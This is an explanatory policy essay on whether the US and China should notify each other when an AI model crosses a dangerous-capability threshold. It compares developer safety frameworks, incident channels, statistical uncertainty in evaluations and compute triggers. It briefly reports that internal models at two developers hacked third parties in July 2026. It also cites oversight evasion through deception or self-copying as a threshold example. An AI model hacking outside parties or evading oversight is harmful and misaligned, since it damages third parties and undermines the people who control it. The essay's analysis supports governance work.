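# Notifying foreign governments when an AI model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold

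## What is being proposed, and what exists today?

Governments that compete in advanced artificial intelligence could agree to tell one another when a model built on their territory turns out to have a dangerous ability. The usual concern is a model that can give substantial help with making biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks largely by itself. No such agreement appears to be in force as of early December 2026. The closest arrangement is a communication channel for AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up. Its reporting criteria are not public.

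Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model. In the tests, the model repeatedly breaks into a copy of a well-defended corporate network without human help. Nobody outside the company has lost anything. The company tells officials in Washington, who must decide whether to tell Beijing. If they do, Chinese banks and grid operators get some time to fix their systems, and Chinese officials are a little less likely to mistake a later accident for an attack. But Beijing also learns that an American firm has something very like a weapon, and roughly how far ahead that firm is. If the officials keep quiet, they protect the firm's lead, but China's first warning may be a break-in. Chinese officials would face the same choice if the company were Chinese.

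Diplomats would class such a message as a confidence-building measure, which reduces the risk that rival states will misread each other without limiting what they may possess. Such measures include advance notice and exchanges of data, and the standard examples are military. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the states of the two Cold War blocs agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. They could still hold the manoeuvres, but they gave up surprise so that their neighbours would have less reason to wonder whether troop movements were an exercise or an invasion.

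The figure of 25,000 makes that rule usable because a general staff knows how many soldiers it is sending into the field. The figure serves as the trigger, the fact that obliges or invites a state to notify once someone has established it. For AI there are two main candidates. A compute trigger depends on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is fairly easy to count. A capability trigger depends on a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability defined before testing began. Such a finding is closer to what people are worried about, but much harder to establish than a headcount.

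### Incidents and crossings

Most of the diplomacy so far has been about incidents, which are events where an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A crossing happens when a model reaches a capability threshold, whether or not anyone has found out yet. The engineers in the example are dealing with a crossing, but no incident has occurred. An incident can also happen without a crossing, as when a weak model put in charge of the valves at a chemical plant causes harm while far below any threshold.

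An incident and a threshold crossing seem to have coincided in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties, including the AI model host Hugging Face, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Both developers paused training on their new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. A rule about incidents would have required notice to foreign governments once the hacking came to light. A rule about threshold crossings would have required it earlier, if anyone had established that the models could hack third parties before they did so.

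The main attraction of notifying foreign governments when a model crosses a threshold is that the warning can come before any harm, when it is more useful.

The drawback of a rule about threshold crossings is that outsiders are less likely to learn of a crossing than of an incident. When a company suffers a break-in, its customers may know, and a foreign government can hear of it without being notified. Perhaps only a few dozen employees know about a crossing. A government that stays silent about one runs much less risk of embarrassment later, so a rule about crossings lacks some of the outside pressure that would help make governments comply with a rule about incidents.

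### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China had tried talking about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology represented the United States, while the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania represented China. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed when the administration changed in Washington, which the Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as another way to stabilize the overall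 relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans were more concerned with national security and the governance of technology.

The current round of diplomacy began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a narrower emphasis, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions on it to start within four to eight weeks.

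Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks mostly about trade. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, also quoted his reason, that the two leading AI powers should be "moving from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had only one sentence on the subject, which was that the teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues".

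Xi's state visit to Washington followed that week, and afterwards each government published its own version of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general, so the channel is not limited to systems cleverer than people. China's State Council used nearly the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and put the next exchange in November rather than by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) matches the State Council's version. The agreement between the two governments' statements is worth something, but the statements contain very little. The Associated Press, in ABC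 News' *China and the US agree* (2026), called the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

Three days after the visit ended in agreement on the channel, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough as a framework for governing AI worldwide. In Beijing Review's version, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he said that China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance.

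The fullest American description came on 10 November, in a speech that Bessent prepared for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to establish a direct channel. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. "Its" most naturally means that each government would report on models from its own companies, which is more awkward than passing on news of a third party's mishap. Bessent also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, and he warned against illusions about how far the two countries'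 interests coincide. The same article reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Probably none of this would cover the company in the example. Its model has done nothing outside a test, and "serious incidents" is an odd way to describe a test result. The exchange of testing practices is closer to the subject, but it covers methods, and officials can explain how they test for hacking ability without disclosing last week's results. The New York proposal could be read more broadly. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group whom Sedensky quotes, called it an "AI risk notification mechanism", and crossing a threshold is certainly a risk. But the governments themselves have referred only to "incidents".

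The United States and China have not published how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or who judges that. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted just before the next summit that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an alert reaches a duty officer with no technical training, and nobody is obliged to answer questions about it, it could easily cause the misunderstanding that Bessent wants to prevent.

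The leaders met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Their public positions were some way apart (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The new item from the meeting concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on his return that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is open, or that the November session of the dialogue took place. The two presidents should meet for a fourth time in Miami in December.

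### Proposals from outside government

Several groups had outlined such a channel before the governments announced one. The most detailed plan comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Karson and Koh wrote *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* after the Beijing summit, when Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model had unsettled people in both countries. They propose a voluntary line that would carry only technical facts about incidents. It would not be used to assign blame or trade intelligence, and hostile acts that one state attributes to the other would be handled elsewhere. In one version, the State Department would run the American end, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's Foreign Ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace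 Administration, which regulates AI there.

They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent large-scale response. They expressly exclude slow-onset problems. The break-ins in the example happened on a test network, endangered no one and required no large-scale response, so the company's finding falls outside the definition on at least two counts.

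The incident channel could be widened to cover threshold crossings, and its proposers want to leave room for a broader scope later. But this would conflict with another of their conditions, that the channel give neither side an asymmetric advantage. Notices of crossings would almost inevitably be lopsided because the country that is ahead would send most of them, whereas incidents can happen in any country.

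Even so, their scheme requires some judgment about capability. One of their examples of an incident that warrants a call is the theft, by non-state actors, of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it). Stealing a harmless model's weights is a matter for the company's lawyers, but whether a theft justifies calling Beijing depends on what the model can do, and officials in Washington need some idea of that before they call. On this point, officials need much the same knowledge to use an incident channel as they would to apply a capability trigger, though they need it later and more urgently.

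A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, offers more opportunity to disclose threshold crossings. It recommends a standing body with a coordinating group and several subgroups, modeled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. The body would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information on both, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. The notification procedures again cover only incidents, but the routine exchange also covers risks. The plan would not require a government to tell the other about a crossing, but it could do so at an ordinary meeting, without issuing an alert.

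Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress called for an "AI red phone" for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time. "Concern" is a broader term than "incident", and it could well cover the company's finding if officials were concerned about it. But this also makes it a weak trigger, because a state that would rather not call can always decide that it isn't concerned enough.

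The second item on the think tank's list is that the two countries should jointly define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI. The phrase comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which many people read as setting out Beijing's conditions for the talks. In it, CCTV asked for a distinction between genuine threats and "merely technological competition". Chinese suggestions of joint testing were circulating at the same time. The think tank would start with a narrow definition and expand it over time. An agreed definition that specified levels of ability would be close to a capability threshold. But under the think tank's proposal, meeting the definition would call for steps to slow AI development, which is much more ambitious than sending a notification. A government might accept a definition for sending notices but refuse the same one if it could halt its companies' work.

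It is also not clear that the distinction works, because a model that breaks into well-defended networks is both a security threat and a competitive lead. The same CCTV post complained that the United States should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to disclose risks. The Center for American Progress replies that much of this is already under way, with investigations by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from 2028. Still, the complaint shows how the Chinese government might receive a request to report threshold crossings if it came from the United States alone.

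The proposal closest to a capability trigger predates all of these and came from scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, produced a statement in Venice in September 2024. The signatories called for an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of preparedness measures, including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires. A tripwire is a sign of danger, fixed in advance, that triggers some action, and a capability threshold is an obvious candidate for one. Combining disclosure with such a tripwire would come close to creating a duty to report crossings. However, the statement does not specify which government would be told of a crossing or how soon, and the signatories spoke for themselves, not for their governments.

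### The record of the hotlines

A channel is useful only if the other side answers. The United States and China already have a hotline between the two capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, and Karson and Koh review the record of both. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The defense link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China left it dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon. China never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several related military dialogues in retaliation for Pelosi's visit, and that was enough to make the link useless.

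It is debatable how much these failures matter for notices of threshold crossings. All four happened during disputes, when answering the phone would itself have been a political gesture, and a notice about a test result need not arrive during one. Such a notice can also usually wait two days, while a message about a cyberattack in progress cannot, so the slowness of the defense link would matter less.

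However, a government that is angry about Taiwan or tariffs has hardly any reason to keep up an exchange about evaluations, even if it has some reason to answer a call about an AI system attacking its power grid. In August 2022, Beijing called off the maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren take as their model, among other dialogues. The AI channel grew out of trade negotiations, under a tariff truce that the leaders extended in September by only two months.

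Karson and Koh's remedy is to put the channel under civilian control, where they expect political shocks to do less damage, and to use it regularly for ordinary business so that it still works in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to. Notices of crossings might help with that, because models reach new levels of ability several times a year. Serious incidents will, with luck, be rare, so a channel used only for them would be idle most of the time.

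## What counts as crossing a dangerous-capability threshold?

An official can report a crossing only if someone has written down a threshold, and so far AI developers have written most of them. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous levels of ability and what the company will do when a model reaches one. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of them with capability thresholds. None of the twelve developers was from mainland China.

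Many of these policies rest on if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. A duty to notify a foreign government would add a second requirement under the same condition, which is convenient because developers already do the testing.

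However, a company writes its thresholds to manage its own safeguards, and it can rewrite them. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Two of those revisions changed its threshold for automated AI research, and another changed its threshold for novel weapons. The meaning of an agreement that referred to the company's thresholds would have changed each time they did, without either government doing anything.

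What a company does after a model crosses a threshold can change too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to take those industry-wide measures alone. So a foreign government told that an Anthropic model had crossed a threshold could not infer that work on the model had stopped.

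### The parts of a threshold

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Another developer might choose differently on almost every phrase of this definition.

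One of Anthropic's thresholds covers help with chemical and biological weapons for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The May 2025 version also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The person's expertise matters because help that is useless to a professor may be exactly what a student lacks. Anthropic has a separate threshold for well-resourced teams trying to develop novel weapons. Without AI help, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A specialized design tool might give the team what it needs without helping the student.

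What counts as "significantly" depends on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world where the best AI models are those from 2023, but it states no baseline for known weapons.

The choice of baseline matters more every year. If testers compare a new model with whatever people can already download, a series of small improvements may never count as significant, even though together they make an unskilled amateur dangerous. If testers use a baseline fixed in 2021, the improvements add up, but every leading model soon crosses the threshold. A notice about the first such model would be useful to a foreign government, but by the fifteenth it would add very little.

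Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may contain extensive knowledge of weapons that it does not reveal. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures". Microsoft's lowest risk level, by contrast, includes a model that does not respond to questions about attacks with such weapons. Read literally, this definition would give the lowest rating to a very knowledgeable model that refused to answer.

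For notification, it seems better to judge the model with its safeguards off. The Carnegie primer points out that users can often get around a model's restrictions with prompts, and that anyone who holds the weights can undo its refusal training. A government worried about theft needs to know what a thief could do with the model. Barnett (2026) goes further in *The Closing Window* and counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so. That may be prudent for his purpose of keeping open the option to prevent such models from being trained at all. But it would be hard to apply as a trigger for notices, because testers would have to guess what every future modification might achieve.

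The wording of a threshold usually leaves out the test and the passing score. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It explained that preset tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. These reasons are sensible for a company, but the approach lets a foreign government know what the company is worried about without knowing what result would have counted as a crossing.

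### From the wording to a decision

The Carnegie primer describes an ideal test, too dangerous to run, of whether a model has crossed a threshold for helping novices build weapons. Testers would recruit reasonably talented people with some time and money but no relevant expertise, and instruct them to produce and release a particular weapon. Some would have the model, and the others would have only search engines and textbooks. The model would have crossed the threshold if the people using it succeeded reasonably often, and more often than the others.

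A practical version replaces the weapon with a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties in the laboratory, but this is still slow and expensive. Testers can instead have a human expert play the part of the model and advise novices over a chat program, which shows where novices get stuck and what kind of advice helps. They can then turn the transcripts into questions for real models. The cheapest tests, and the most common when the primer appeared, only check whether a model can answer questions about chemistry and biology.

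Each of these steps makes the test quicker, but also easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an easy test is unlikely to be much use to a weapon maker, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance. If the model does well, it might be dangerous, or it might only be good at answering questions.

Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. According to the company's system card, a document that describes a model's tests, the internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The model seemed to help a good deal with planning, but someone with a written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

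Anthropic had ruled out the possibility that any earlier model had crossed its threshold, but concluded that it could not do so for Opus 4. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it released the model with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges and tighter security around the weights. If a notification rule had been in force, US officials would have had to decide whether to notify the Chinese government when a developer could not rule out a crossing but had not confirmed one.

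### The same model under different frameworks

The three leading American developers all have thresholds for weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and these thresholds look similar at first. The table below gives a paraphrase of Anthropic's wording from July 2026, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording as METR quoted it in December 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Kind of harm |
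|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |

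Suppose a model can talk a student through making a simple poison that might kill a dozen people. This seems to meet OpenAI's wording, since the poison is a known chemical threat, but not Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's, which both require much greater harm. OpenAI's framework as a whole is about severe harm, though, so its staff might read the threshold more narrowly. If the model instead helped with a large radiological device, only Google DeepMind's threshold would cover it.

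The difference is greatest for hacking. If the American company whose model keeps breaking into a copy of a well-defended network were OpenAI, this would very likely be a crossing, because OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity includes automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. A company with Anthropic's list could get the same test result and have no crossing to declare, though it would presumably still be worried. Anthropic describes its policy as focused on the most central measures rather than comprehensive. But a government that relied on such a list to decide when to notify would miss hacking, the ability that has caused most of the trouble in 2026.

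The best-known Chinese counterpart is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published in July 2025. It sets a yellow line, an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red line, which calls for suspending development or deployment. Assessors consider where a model will be used and who might misuse it, as well as what it can do, so in principle an unchanged model could move closer to a line because its developer released it more widely. The American thresholds in the table depend on what the model can do, regardless of where it is deployed.

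Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to a range of recent models that same month. It found that none had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattack, but it put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. This would not have counted as a crossing at OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company has a threshold for persuasion. Google DeepMind has one for harmful manipulation. If each government reported crossings by its own country's standards, Beijing might send Washington notices about persuasive chatbots, which Washington might consider trivial, and not understand why it received no similar notices in return.

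### What governments undertook in Seoul

Governments once set out to agree on common thresholds. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States but not China, signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement*. They agreed to identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

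The ministers gave two examples. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, such as by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Specifying non-state actors was probably wise, because rival governments can agree more easily about the threat from terrorists than about each other's weapons research. But the ministers gave no baseline for judging whether a model helped "meaningfully", and they set no test or score.

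The declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit set no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Governments do not appear to have agreed on a shared set of thresholds since.

Companies have gone further than governments in defining thresholds. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu in China, agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks with their own thresholds, and four more joined later. Regulators then built on this work. As METR notes, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Both let developers decide where to set the levels. Under the European code, a developer whose model passes its highest level must also add a higher one.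 This would be useful for notification, because otherwise a government could run out of crossings to report while models kept improving.

Anthropic recommends in its policy that countries regulating in this area harmonize their rules, including their standards of evidence, which may be the harder part. Two governments could adopt the same wording about novices and weapons and still disagree about almost every model because one requires proof that the model is dangerous and the other requires proof that it is safe.

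### Shown, not ruled out, or expected

Companies treat a threshold as crossed on three different kinds of evidence. The first is test results showing that a model has the ability. OpenAI found that its o1-preview and o1-mini models reached its "medium" level for biological risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. This was under an earlier version of its framework, and "medium" was not high enough to prevent release. For hacking, the evidence can be very direct, such as a model breaking into a network.

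In other cases the company can't show whether the model has the ability. This was true of Opus 4, and such cases are becoming more common. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold it then used for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, one of the steps that crossing the threshold would have required.

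The company may also expect a crossing soon. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in a second amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Its explanation, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), was that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on anything it had seen current models do. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

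There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration, which has occurred if the company can "observe or expect" AI capabilities to progress at double the baseline rate, and if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline is the fastest progress the company saw over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

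Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as in two years at the old rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9×. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81×, so a company that has doubled its rate must achieve an 81× gain in one year. This is harder than doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

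An expected acceleration is not strictly a crossing, because no model has yet reached the threshold. There is still a good argument for acting on it. Progress takes months to measure, and a developer that waited for the doubling to show up in its data might not announce it until the next doubling was under way. But foreign governments would find a forecast difficult to use. They can't ask to see the model, because there may not be one, and if nothing happens for six months they can't tell whether the forecast was wrong, premature or meant to impress investors. The last is plausible when the announcement appears in a prospectus.

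A notification rule would therefore need to specify which kind of finding requires a government to notify others. If the rule covered only models shown to have a dangerous ability, the US government would have had nothing to report in November. If it covered any determination by a developer, the US government would have had to send a notice, although the announcement was available to Chinese officials at the same time as investors.

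### When the score is close to the line

Even when everyone accepts the threshold and the test, the result may not settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose two governments agree that a model crosses it by being able to complete at least 50% of a certain class of hacking tasks. Testers give the model 40 such tasks, and it completes 23, or 57.5%.

The model completed 23 of the 40 tasks, a score of 57.5%, but its true success rate could still be below the 50% threshold. The 40 tasks are only a sample of those the testers might have set, and a different 40 would probably have produced a different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.575 × 0.425/40), or about 0.078. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, giving a range of about 42% to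 73%, and the threshold is well inside it. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50% would complete 23 or more of the 40 tasks about one time in five.

The verdict then depends on the burden of proof. The model has crossed if the score alone decides, but not if the testers must be confident that its true rate is at least 50%, which would require 26 successes. If the developer must instead be confident that the true rate is below 50%, the model counts as having crossed, as it would with any score above 14. Scores from 15 to 25 are therefore open to argument, and they cover much of the range where a disputed model is likely to fall.

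At the same success rate, about 170 tasks would narrow the interval enough to exclude 50%, but good hacking tasks take a lot of work to build. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and fairly chosen. If half of them depend on the same trick, the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A model whose true rate was 45% would score 50% or more nearly a third of the time. A developer that tested three such models in a year and relied on the score alone would more likely than not report at least one crossing that hadn't happened.

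Anthropic's result on its acceleration threshold was too close to call. In a public report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

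The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance for safety, but under a rule that requires a notice at 2, it could decide whether a foreign government receives any notice. A developer or government that preferred not to send one would have a defensible technical reason at 1.97.

### How well do tests stand for danger?

A more basic objection is that benchmark scores are a poor measure of risk, so even a precise score would be the wrong thing to report. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, laboratory skill, patience and luck, and must avoid getting caught. A model that answers every question on a biology test meets only some of these needs. It may also have memorized answers to similar questions from its training data, a problem the Carnegie primer also raises. Anthropic concedes that the science of evaluation is not mature enough to predict confidently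 how large a safety margin developers should leave below a threshold.

The objection is stronger now than it was in 2024, at least for biology. The usual reply is that easy tests are meant only to identify models that lack the dangerous capability. A model that can't answer textbook questions probably can't coach a novice through the laboratory work either. That reply held while models were failing the tests. Once a model passes, the developer has to run slower and more realistic trials or fall back on saying that the capability "cannot be ruled out".

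The argument that a capability may exist only in tests is much weaker for hacking, because the test can be nearly the same as the real activity. A copy of a corporate network may differ from a real one, for instance by having nobody watching for intruders, but the model still has to find the flaws and exploit them. The break-ins of July 2026, when internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked third parties, are strong evidence that this ability exists outside tests.

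Notification also requires less of a test than a release decision. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to estimate the overall risk, while a government sending a notice only has to report what the model did and under what conditions. The danger to China's power grid, for example, depends on the state of the grid, which Chinese officials know better than anyone in Washington. A notice that gave the tasks, the score and the margin of error would be useful to them even if the sender couldn't use those results to estimate the probability of disaster.

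The objection does count against choosing a measure only because it is precise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect what models learn later in training, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

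## Is measured capability a better trigger than training compute?

Governments could avoid most of the arguments about baselines and scores by using a compute trigger, which does not depend on what a model can do. European and American lawmakers already use compute in their domestic rules, and most proposals for an AI treaty use it too. But compute matters only as a sign of a model's capabilities, and developers have found several ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

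### Counting the operations

Training compute is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

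A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly five times the European Union's line of 10²⁵ and about half of California's line of 10²⁶.

The formula is crude but works well. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a much more detailed calculation. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N includes only the active parameters.

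Someone who doesn't know the model's size can estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of training and the share of top speed achieved in practice. For example, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second if they achieve 40% of their top speed. At that rate, training the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 87 days. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

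### The lines in European and American law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer may dispute this. The Act therefore treats compute only as evidence of capability.

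According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. In the same notice, the developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the first four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Others include capability evaluations, number of users and access to tools. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after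 six months. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class.

The EU's notification rule may be the closest existing rule to a duty to tell a foreign authority about a powerful model. A Californian company that sells in Europe must notify the European Commission, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that keeping a model in-house may not exempt the company. But the duty falls on companies, and the Commission promises nothing in return. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

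California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its results. In both states, the threshold helps determine which developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order was closer to a compute trigger for notices, since it required developers to report models above the same threshold to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

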